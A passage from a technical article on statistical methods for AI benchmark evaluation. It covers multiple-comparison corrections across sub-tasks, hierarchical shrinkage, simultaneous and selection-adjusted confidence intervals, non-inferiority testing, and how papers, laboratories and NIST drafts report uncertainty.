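| | FWER, 15 items | FWER, 30 items | FWER, 100 items | Best system identified |
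|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.0% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 22.8% |

The last column is the share of simulations in which the truly best system differed significantly from every other system, averaged over tests of all sizes.

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between hypotheses. Suppose an analyst compares systems A, B and C, and has already shown that A and B differ. C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. Shaffer's procedure therefore tests the next p-value at 0.05, whereas Holm's would use 0.05/2.

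Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for tests with at least 30 items and Shaffer's procedure for smaller ones. On real benchmark data with only ten items, Romano-Wolf gave at least one false positive in 7.8% of simulations. It can also fail on larger tests when the scores are extremely lopsided, because resampling can't produce kinds of result that are missing from the sample. Arawjo therefore advises using Shaffer's procedure for every comparison if any system has fewer than five correct answers or fewer than five incorrect ones. A system that gets 46 of 50 items right has only four incorrect answers, so this rule would apply.

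The case for Romano-Wolf over Shaffer is modest even at 30 items or more. Romano-Wolf's FWER is closer to the intended 5%, but on average it didn't identify the best system more often. The two procedures were tied on right-or-wrong scores and almost tied on graded ones. On real right-or-wrong data, Shaffer's procedure succeeded in 15.1% of simulations and Romano-Wolf in 14.3%. These averages include very small tests, so Romano-Wolf may still have an advantage on larger ones.

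Neither recommendation carries over directly to one pair of systems tested on many sub-tasks. Showing that the systems differ in algebra implies nothing about history, so all nine remaining null hypotheses could still be true, and Shaffer's procedure gives exactly Holm's cut-offs. Comparisons of A with B and A with C are correlated because both use A's scores, whereas sub-tasks with separate items share no scores. Holm's method is the natural choice for those sub-tasks. If the sub-tests instead measure different properties of the same records, Romano-Wolf may be worth the extra work when there are enough discordant records.

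### Which tests belong to one family?

Which tests should be corrected together depends on the claim they support. If a developer would announce an improvement after a win on any of ten sub-tasks, all ten tests should be corrected together as one family, because a false positive on any of them would produce a false announcement. If ten separate teams each use one sub-task to make their own decision, and nobody selects the best result, it is defensible to run each test without correcting for the other nine.

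A claim that the new system is better on every sub-task needs no correction. It requires all ten tests to succeed, so if even one sub-task has no true improvement, the chance of a false claim is at most 5%. (Such a claim would almost never succeed with 50 items per sub-task.)

An ordered plan can answer the overall question without making the sub-task tests any stricter:

1. Test the overall delta at the 0.05 level. If it isn't significant, make no claims of significance about sub-tasks.
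2. If it is significant, test a short list of sub-tasks named in advance, using Holm's method.
3. Report the other sub-tasks as exploratory, and test any interesting result on new items.

The first two steps together have an FWER of at most 5%. If there is no true overall difference, the analyst reaches the second step only after a false positive in the first, which happens at most 5% of the time. If there is a true overall difference, the first step can't produce a false positive, and Holm's method keeps the FWER of the second step to at most 5%.

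In the running example, the overall p-value is about 0.02, so the analyst could go on to the second step. With two named sub-tasks of 50 items each, the stricter cut-off is 0.025. The minimum detectable difference is then about 21 points, compared with about 25 after a Bonferroni correction for ten sub-tasks. Naming sub-tasks can also make results significant that would not be significant in a larger family. For example, if the two named sub-tasks had the illustrative p-values 0.012 and 0.030, both would be significant. The analyst can't choose the two sub-tasks after seeing the results, because the correction would then have to cover all ten tests.

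The plan works badly when a system improves some sub-tasks and harms others. The gains and losses may cancel in the overall delta, which would block any claim about sub-tasks with real changes. An analyst who expects this could split the error rate in advance, for example by testing the overall delta at 0.01 and using Holm's method on the sub-tasks at 0.04. The two error rates add up to 0.05, so the analyst can run the sub-task tests whatever the overall result.

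### When extra comparisons change old verdicts

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) object to correction altogether. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, they argue that a verdict about two systems should not depend on which other systems appear in the same table. They compared time series classification algorithms on 108 data sets, using a Wilcoxon test for each pair of algorithms.

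Their published p-values for five algorithms show the problem clearly. Two of the ten comparisons are significant without a correction but not under Holm's method. If we drop one algorithm, ROCKET, six comparisons remain and both verdicts change, although neither comparison involves ROCKET:

| Comparison | Uncorrected p-value | Holm cut-off with ROCKET | Holm cut-off without ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
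| MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.0489 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They compared four algorithms alongside 3,876 different sets of four others. The results for the original four stayed the same, but their pattern of significance depended on which set was added. Four patterns appeared, the most common with 48% of the sets and the rarest with 3%.

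They also make three broader objections. A researcher who wants to show that a new algorithm is "not significantly worse" than the best one can add comparisons until the correction makes the difference non-significant. A proper count of tests would include every variant that researchers tried and discarded, which is rarely possible. And a correction reduces false positives but misses more real differences, and there is no general reason to consider false positives the worse error. They propose instead a table showing, for each pair of algorithms, the mean difference, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected p-value as a description of the data.

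The same instability affects sub-tasks. Suppose the benchmark with the ten illustrative p-values gains ten more sub-tasks. They might all be clear wins with p-values near zero, or they might all have p-values above 0.5. The number of significant results among the original ten would be:

| | Original benchmark | With ten clear wins added | With ten large p-values added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1 | 1 | 1 |
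| Holm | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Benjamini-Hochberg is the least stable of these corrections when sub-tasks are added. Adding sub-tasks that the system wins easily can make a p-value of 0.030 significant, because the method limits false positives to an expected 5% of the significant results, and a longer list of significant results leaves room for more of them. With Holm's correction, the results for the original sub-tasks stay the same if every added sub-task is significant, but they can change if some are not.

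Evidence about one pair of systems doesn't change when someone tests another pair, so the objection is correct on that point. But the correction addresses whether a list of significant results is likely to contain a false one, which depends on the length of the list. Leaving out the correction also makes manipulation easier in the other direction, since a developer can keep adding sub-tasks until one shows a significant win. Most researchers already accept one correction without noticing it, because an ordinary two-sided test is, as Hemerik points out, a Bonferroni correction for two one-sided tests.

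Fixing the family of tests before the evaluation leaves much less room for manipulation. This is easier when comparing one pair of systems on a published benchmark, where the designers have already chosen the sub-tasks, than when the researcher chooses the rival systems. Discarded variants are a harder problem, but they are a reason to keep a fresh set of test items rather than to count no tests.

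Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed difference depends on the purpose. A public claim that a model has improved in medicine deserves a strict correction. A developer checking for drops in accuracy before a release may prefer a list with some false alarms, because missing a real drop is worse than rechecking a sub-task. Publishing the uncorrected p-values for every test lets readers redo the correction with a different family of tests if they disagree with the analyst's choice.

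### Shrinking the deltas towards the average

A hierarchical model changes the estimates instead of the cut-offs. It assumes that the true sub-task deltas are spread around a common average, then uses the results from all sub-tasks to improve each estimate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies such models to repeated answers on benchmark items. It describes this "partial pooling" as a middle course between complete pooling, which would give every item the same estimate, and no pooling, which would estimate each item from its own data alone.

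With roughly normal errors, the estimate for a sub-task is

w × (its observed delta) + (1 − w) × (average delta), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true deltas between sub-tasks, and SE is the standard error of the sub-task's observed delta. Suppose the average delta is 5 points, as in the running example, τ is 6 points, and one sub-task shows a lead of 16 points:

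| Items in the sub-task | Standard error | Weight on its own result | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 | 0.14 | +6.5 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 0.44 | +9.9 |
| 450 | 2.2 | 0.88 | +14.6 |

The smaller the sub-task, the more its estimate moves towards the average. This shrinkage reduces the exaggeration from singling out the largest of several noisy results. It also reduces the uncertainty, if the model is right. For a 50-item sub-task in a benchmark of ten sub-tasks, the standard error falls from 6.7 points to about 4.8 if τ is known.

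In practice, the analyst has to estimate τ from the same table. A simple method subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed deltas. With only ten sub-tasks, the result is unreliable. Even if τ were 6 points, about one time in six the observed deltas would be so similar that the estimate would be zero, and every sub-task would get the same delta. A full Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of τ, which avoids giving every sub-task the same delta but makes the prior more important.

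Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, developed a model of this kind for two classifiers tested on many data sets. The model analyses all the data sets together, which makes its estimate of each difference more accurate than the usual average for that data set alone. It also gives the probability that the two classifiers are equivalent for practical purposes, which a corrected p-value cannot.

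*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used partial pooling to compare people who had access to language models with people who had only the internet, on five biology tasks. The researchers fitted some statistical models that treated the tasks independently and others that partially pooled them. They then compared how well the models that also accounted for each participant's skill predicted held-out results, and selected the partially pooled one.

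Partial pooling makes sense only if the sub-tasks are similar enough that results on one help predict results on another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools related subdomains within each domain and treats the domains as independent. Similarly, an analyst might pool algebra with geometry but not with translation.

A hierarchical model doesn't guarantee a particular FWER, and it can hide a sub-task that really differs from the rest. With the 50-item weight from the table, an observed loss of 15 points would shrink to a loss of about 4 if the average lead were still 5. That is reasonable if the loss is one noisy result among ten similar sub-tasks, but misleading if a change to the model has broken one skill. A developer looking for such failures should also check the unshrunk deltas.

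## How should the sub-task intervals be reported?

Suppose that, of 50 reasoning items, only the new system gets ten right and only the baseline gets two right. The new system leads by 16 points, and the Bonett-Price interval, which suits small sub-tasks, runs from +1.9 to +28.9. The interval excludes zero, so a reader would call the lead significant. But if reasoning has the second smallest p-value of ten sub-tasks, Holm's method multiplies that p-value by nine, raising it from 0.022 to 0.20, and the lead is no longer significant.

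Both numbers are correct. The p-value is adjusted for the other nine sub-tasks and the interval is not, so a table that prints them side by side contradicts itself. Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli (2009) observe in *Selective inference in complex research* that researchers have learned to correct their tests for multiplicity but usually leave their intervals unadjusted.

### Ordinary intervals

An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the delta, or about 13 points for a typical 50-item sub-task. If the ten sub-tasks have separate items, all ten intervals contain their true values in only about 60% of studies (0.95¹⁰).

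These intervals suit a reader who had one sub-task in mind before seeing the results, such as a hospital that only needs the medicine row, but not a reader who picks a row because its result looks good. If the true lead were five points on every sub-task, the ordinary interval would miss it for about 25% of the sub-tasks with a significant result, because most of those results are significant partly through luck.

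Reporting ordinary intervals is honest if the column is labelled "not adjusted for ten sub-tasks". The uncorrected p-values belong beside them, with any corrected ones in a separate column.

### Simultaneous intervals

Simultaneous 95% intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, every one contains its true value. For m independent sub-tasks, Šidák's method gives each interval the level 0.95^(1/m). With ten sub-tasks that level is 99.49%, so each interval extends 2.80 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The intervals are 43% wider, and an analyst would need about twice as many items to restore the original width.

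Simultaneous intervals let the reader single out any row after seeing the results, including the best one. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) explains that intervals with 95% simultaneous coverage also have at least 95% coverage on average over whichever results the reader selects, but the reverse is not true. The interval for the reasoning sub-task becomes −3.9 to +34.6, which includes zero, consistent with the failed test.

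Simultaneous intervals can still disagree with Holm's method in close cases, because Holm's cut-off rises after each significant result, while Šidák's intervals all use the same level. In the previous section's list of ten illustrative p-values, 0.0052 passed Holm's second cut-off of 0.0056. Šidák's cut-off is 0.0051 for every sub-task, so the matching interval would barely include zero. An analyst who wants the p-values and intervals to agree can report Šidák-adjusted p-values, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, though this slightly reduces power.

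The max-T bootstrap can give a smaller multiplier for correlated properties of the same records. With ten properties and a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is about 2.51 instead of 2.80.

On small right-or-wrong tests, though, bootstrap max-T intervals can fail badly. Arawjo measured how often every interval in a set contained its true difference, using 3 to 20 systems compared in pairs on shared items:

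| Items | 15 | 30 | 50 | 100 | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Šidák | 99.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 92.3% |
| Bonferroni | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap max-T | 78.0% | 88.2% | 92.6% | 95.3% | 3.3% |

These figures are for synthetic data. The failures probably happen because the width of a max-T interval is a multiple of the bootstrap standard error, which is zero if two systems never disagree in the sample. On real benchmark data, max-T averaged at least 96% coverage with 20 or more items, but coverage in its worst setting was still 4%.

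Arawjo recommends Šidák's method for tests with fewer than 100 items, and found that max-T's coverage came closer to the intended 95% at around 200 items. The case for Šidák is even stronger when the sub-tasks have separate items, because there is then almost no correlation between them for max-T to use.

Puzzlingly, Šidák's intervals in the simulations were about 5% narrower than Bonferroni's but covered the true value slightly more often. The two multipliers differ by less than 1%, so something else in the implementation must explain most of the difference in width. In practice, an analyst can use either method.

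### Intervals for selected sub-tasks

A press release may mention only the sub-tasks with significant results. In 2005 Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed intervals for this situation, which limit the false coverage rate: the expected share of the reported intervals that miss their true values. (A study that reports no intervals counts as zero.) If the analyst selects R of m sub-tasks and wants a rate of at most 5%, each selected interval gets the level

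1 − 0.05 × R/m.

With four of ten sub-tasks selected, each interval has a confidence level of 98% and extends 2.33 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The level is 99.5% if only one is selected, the same as with Bonferroni, and the usual 95% if all ten are.

The illustrative list shows how this works. The Benjamini-Hochberg method selected four sub-tasks, the last of which had a p-value of 0.014. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that corresponds to a lead of about 16.6 points:

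| Interval | Level | Standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 1.96 | +3.4 to +29.8 |
| Adjusted for selection | 98% | 2.33 | +0.9 to +32.3 |
| Simultaneous | 99.49% | 2.80 | −2.3 to +35.5 |

The selection-adjusted interval excludes zero because Benjamini-Hochberg selects R sub-tasks only if all their p-values are at most 0.05 × R/m, the same error rate that the adjusted intervals use. Benjamini and colleagues point out that this agreement between the tests and the intervals holds when the intervals are symmetric around the estimates. Selection-adjusted intervals are therefore the natural choice to report with Benjamini-Hochberg tests, as simultaneous intervals are with Bonferroni or Holm tests.

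Benjamini and colleagues also show that ordinary intervals can perform badly after severe selection. They simulated 400,000 effects, each with one noisy estimate. The ordinary 95% intervals covered 94.9% of all the effects, but only six of the 58 that Benjamini-Hochberg selected. In a real diabetes study that scanned about 400,000 genetic markers and reported ten associations, the adjustment made the intervals about two and a half times as wide. One gene region had an odds ratio of 1.14, where 1 means no association, and the adjustment widened its interval from 1.08–1.20 to 1.00–1.30.

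Selecting four results out of ten widens the intervals by only 19%. Even that may be more than necessary. Zhao (2022), in *General ways to improve false coverage rate-adjusted selective confidence intervals*, calls Benjamini and Yekutieli's intervals "uniformly inflated" and describes ways to improve them.

The guarantee holds on average over the selected intervals, so it doesn't apply to the largest lead when a reader singles it out. Each interval's width also depends on the other sub-tasks, as Benjamini-Hochberg verdicts do, because adding sub-tasks that the system wins easily raises R/m and narrows every selected interval. Simultaneous intervals are the better choice for a table that lists all ten sub-tasks.

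These methods widen the interval but don't change the estimate. If a lead is overestimated because someone selected it for being large, the wider interval is still centered on that overestimate. Only shrinkage of the kind a hierarchical model provides would reduce the estimate.

### A results table and its methods sentence

The table below divides the running example's 70 wins and 45 losses among ten sub-tasks. The division is invented.

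| Sub-task | Items | Wins | Losses | Delta | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50 | 11 | 1 | +20 | +6.1 to +32.3 | +0.5 to +37.9 | 0.034 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 10 | 2 | +16 | +1.9 to +28.9 | −3.9 to +34.6 | 0.20 |
| Geometry | 50 | 7 | 3 | +8 | −5.2 to +20.6 | −10.7 to +26.1 | 1 |
| History | 50 | 8 | 5 | +6 | −8.7 to +20.3 | −15.0 to +26.5 | 1 |
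| Law | 50 | 6 | 4 | +4 | −9.2 to +16.9 | −14.7 to +22.4 | 1 |
| Coding | 50 | 6 | 5 | +2 | −11.7 to +15.5 | −17.5 to +21.3 | 1 |
| Medicine | 50 | 7 | 6 | +2 | −12.7 to +16.5 | −18.9 to +22.8 | 1 |
| Science | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −13.1 to +13.1 | −18.7 to +18.7 | 1 |
| Translation | 50 | 6 | 7 | −2 | −16.5 to +12.7 | −22.8 to +18.9 | 1 |
| Summarising | 50 | 4 | 7 | −6 | −19.3 to +7.7 | −25.1 to +13.5 | 1 |
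| **All items** | 500 | 70 | 45 | +5.0 | +0.8 to +9.2 | | 0.02 (one test, uncorrected) |

A published table needs only one of the two interval columns. This table includes both to show how they differ in the reasoning row. The sub-task intervals are not quite centred on the deltas because the Bonett-Price method adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss.

A methods sentence for this table could read:

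> We resampled the 500 items with replacement 10,000 times (seed 20261201), keeping both systems' scores on each item together, to get the overall percentile interval and re-centred p-value. For each sub-task, we report two Bonett-Price intervals, one unadjusted and one at Šidák's level for ten intervals. We also report McNemar mid-p values with Holm's correction over a family of ten tests that we fixed before the evaluation.

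The sentence gives the resampling unit, the resample count, the seed, the types of interval, the family and the corrections. If several questions shared a passage, "items" would have to become "passages". The paper should also make clear that each system answered each item once, since repeated answers would need averaging first.

A reader can use the columns of wins and losses, together with the number of items, to recompute every sub-task interval and p-value in the table and to redo the correction for a different family of tests.

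From this table, a developer could report that the new system is better by about five points overall. Its lead in algebra is still significant after the correction, but the simultaneous interval runs from half a point to 38 points, so the size of that lead is very uncertain. The table doesn't show that algebra improved more than the other sub-tasks, because the single test for differences between sub-tasks gives a total of about 13, below the 16.9 needed for significance.

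### Zero in the interval does not mean equal

In the science row, each system wins five items, so the delta is zero. This doesn't show that the systems are equally good at science, because the ordinary interval runs from −13 to +13 points, and a system that had lost ten points of accuracy in science could easily produce the same result.

Software can encourage the mistake. Arawjo's evalstats package prints a plain-language summary that may describe a system as "tied with" another as best when the test found no significant difference between them. With 50 items, two systems can be tied in this sense while differing by far more than a user would tolerate. The phrase "not distinguishable with this test" is clumsier but accurate.

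To support a claim of equality, an analyst has to set a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. By convention this is a 90% interval, because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. The 90% interval for science is about ±11 points, so the data could support equivalence only with a margin of more than 11 points, which would be useless for most purposes.

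### "No worse than the baseline"

Often the only concern is whether the new system is worse, for instance when it is cheaper. A non-inferiority test addresses this using only the lower end of the interval. The analyst chooses a margin before the evaluation, say five points. If the lower end of the 95% interval is above −5, the analyst claims that the new system is at most five points worse than the baseline. In the running example, the lower end for all items is +0.8, so the claim holds. Among the sub-tasks, taken one at a time with ordinary intervals, it holds for algebra and reasoning but narrowly fails for geometry, where the lower end is −5.2 even though the new system won seven items and lost three.

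The margin should be the largest drop in accuracy that users would accept in exchange for the lower cost, and it should be chosen before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, someone who sees an interval with a lower end of −5.2 points could set the margin at six points so that the system passes.

The sample-size formula is the one for detecting a difference, with the margin in place of the difference. If the systems are truly equal and disagree on 23% of items, showing with 80% power that the loss is under five points takes

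n = 7.85 × 0.23/0.05², or about 720 items.

A two-point margin would take about 4,500 items. Tight margins are more practical when the systems rarely disagree, as with a model and its compressed copy. At 4.2% disagreement, a one-point margin takes about 3,300 items.

Kübler and colleagues' model with 8-bit weights lost 0.11 points overall. This loss was not significant, but that alone doesn't show that it is small. The one-sided p-value of 0.21 implies a standard error of about 0.14 points, so the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.2. If they had set a margin of half a point in advance, they could have claimed that the compressed model's average accuracy across all items was no more than half a point worse. The claim would not have extended to the science benchmark GPQA, where the model did noticeably worse.

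A claim of "no worse on any of the ten sub-tasks" needs no correction, like a claim of improvement on every sub-task, but it needs many more items. If each test had 80% power and the systems were equally accurate on every sub-task, all ten tests would succeed only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% with a five-point margin would take about 1,450 items per sub-task.

Repeated non-inferiority tests can also let small losses accumulate. If each release can be up to two points worse than the one before, the fifth could be up to eight points worse than the first. Comparing every release with the same baseline prevents this.

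### What papers and laboratories report

In most benchmark papers, the question of which interval to report doesn't arise. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, an undated blog post, Arawjo cites a survey that found only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical tests. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of existing methods, finds that the tools exist but adoption is uneven.

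According to Arawjo, when AI laboratories do plot error bars, they nearly always show one standard error either side of the score, and often don't label them. He quotes a label from Anthropic that mentions bootstrap sampling within problems but doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. The only report he found with clearly labelled 95% intervals came from METR, which evaluates AI models. His account is an impression from recent posts, not a systematic count.

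The missing label matters because error bars that look the same can imply very different p-values. If two independent error bars of equal length just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 when the bars show one standard error and about 0.006 when they show 95% intervals. For sub-tasks, it is simpler to plot the deltas with their own intervals, so that readers only have to compare each interval with zero. Arawjo also suggests bars that fade out beyond the 95% limits, because experiments found that people draw more accurate conclusions from them than from bars with hard ends.

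*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is a good example for these reporting choices. The benchmark tests whether language models can tell when a character in a story should change a belief. Its 2,415 instances come from only 220 stories, about 11 per story, so the story is the natural unit to redraw. *MuSeToM* evaluates 18 models on two tasks, each with and without a distracting clue. Testing the effect of the clue for every model and task would take 36 comparisons, and Holm's first cut-off would be 0.05/36, or about 0.0014.

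The main results table marks the best model in each column in bold. On the simplest task, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 86.05% and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 85.34%. By Wang's rule of thumb from earlier, the paired standard error of that gap is about 0.7 points, even if we ignore the shared stories. MiniMax-M2.5's bolded lead is therefore at most about one standard error.

### Official guidance

NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing voluntary guidance on this kind of evaluation. It released the initial public draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. Arawjo, who still cited the document as a working draft in September, says that under the draft, evaluators should report confidence intervals, and adds that such guidelines often don't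 recommend particular methods.

International guidance also leaves the matter open. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on the initial draft of AI 800-2. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything and to consider whether a benchmark has enough items for adequate statistical power, but it explicitly excludes the interpretation of results.

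NIST's February report on benchmark and generalized accuracy, AI 800-3, is more technical. NIST applied statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that the statistical models could estimate generalized accuracy and measure its uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. In November 2026, NIST also released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on a different kind of study, with comments open until 22 February.
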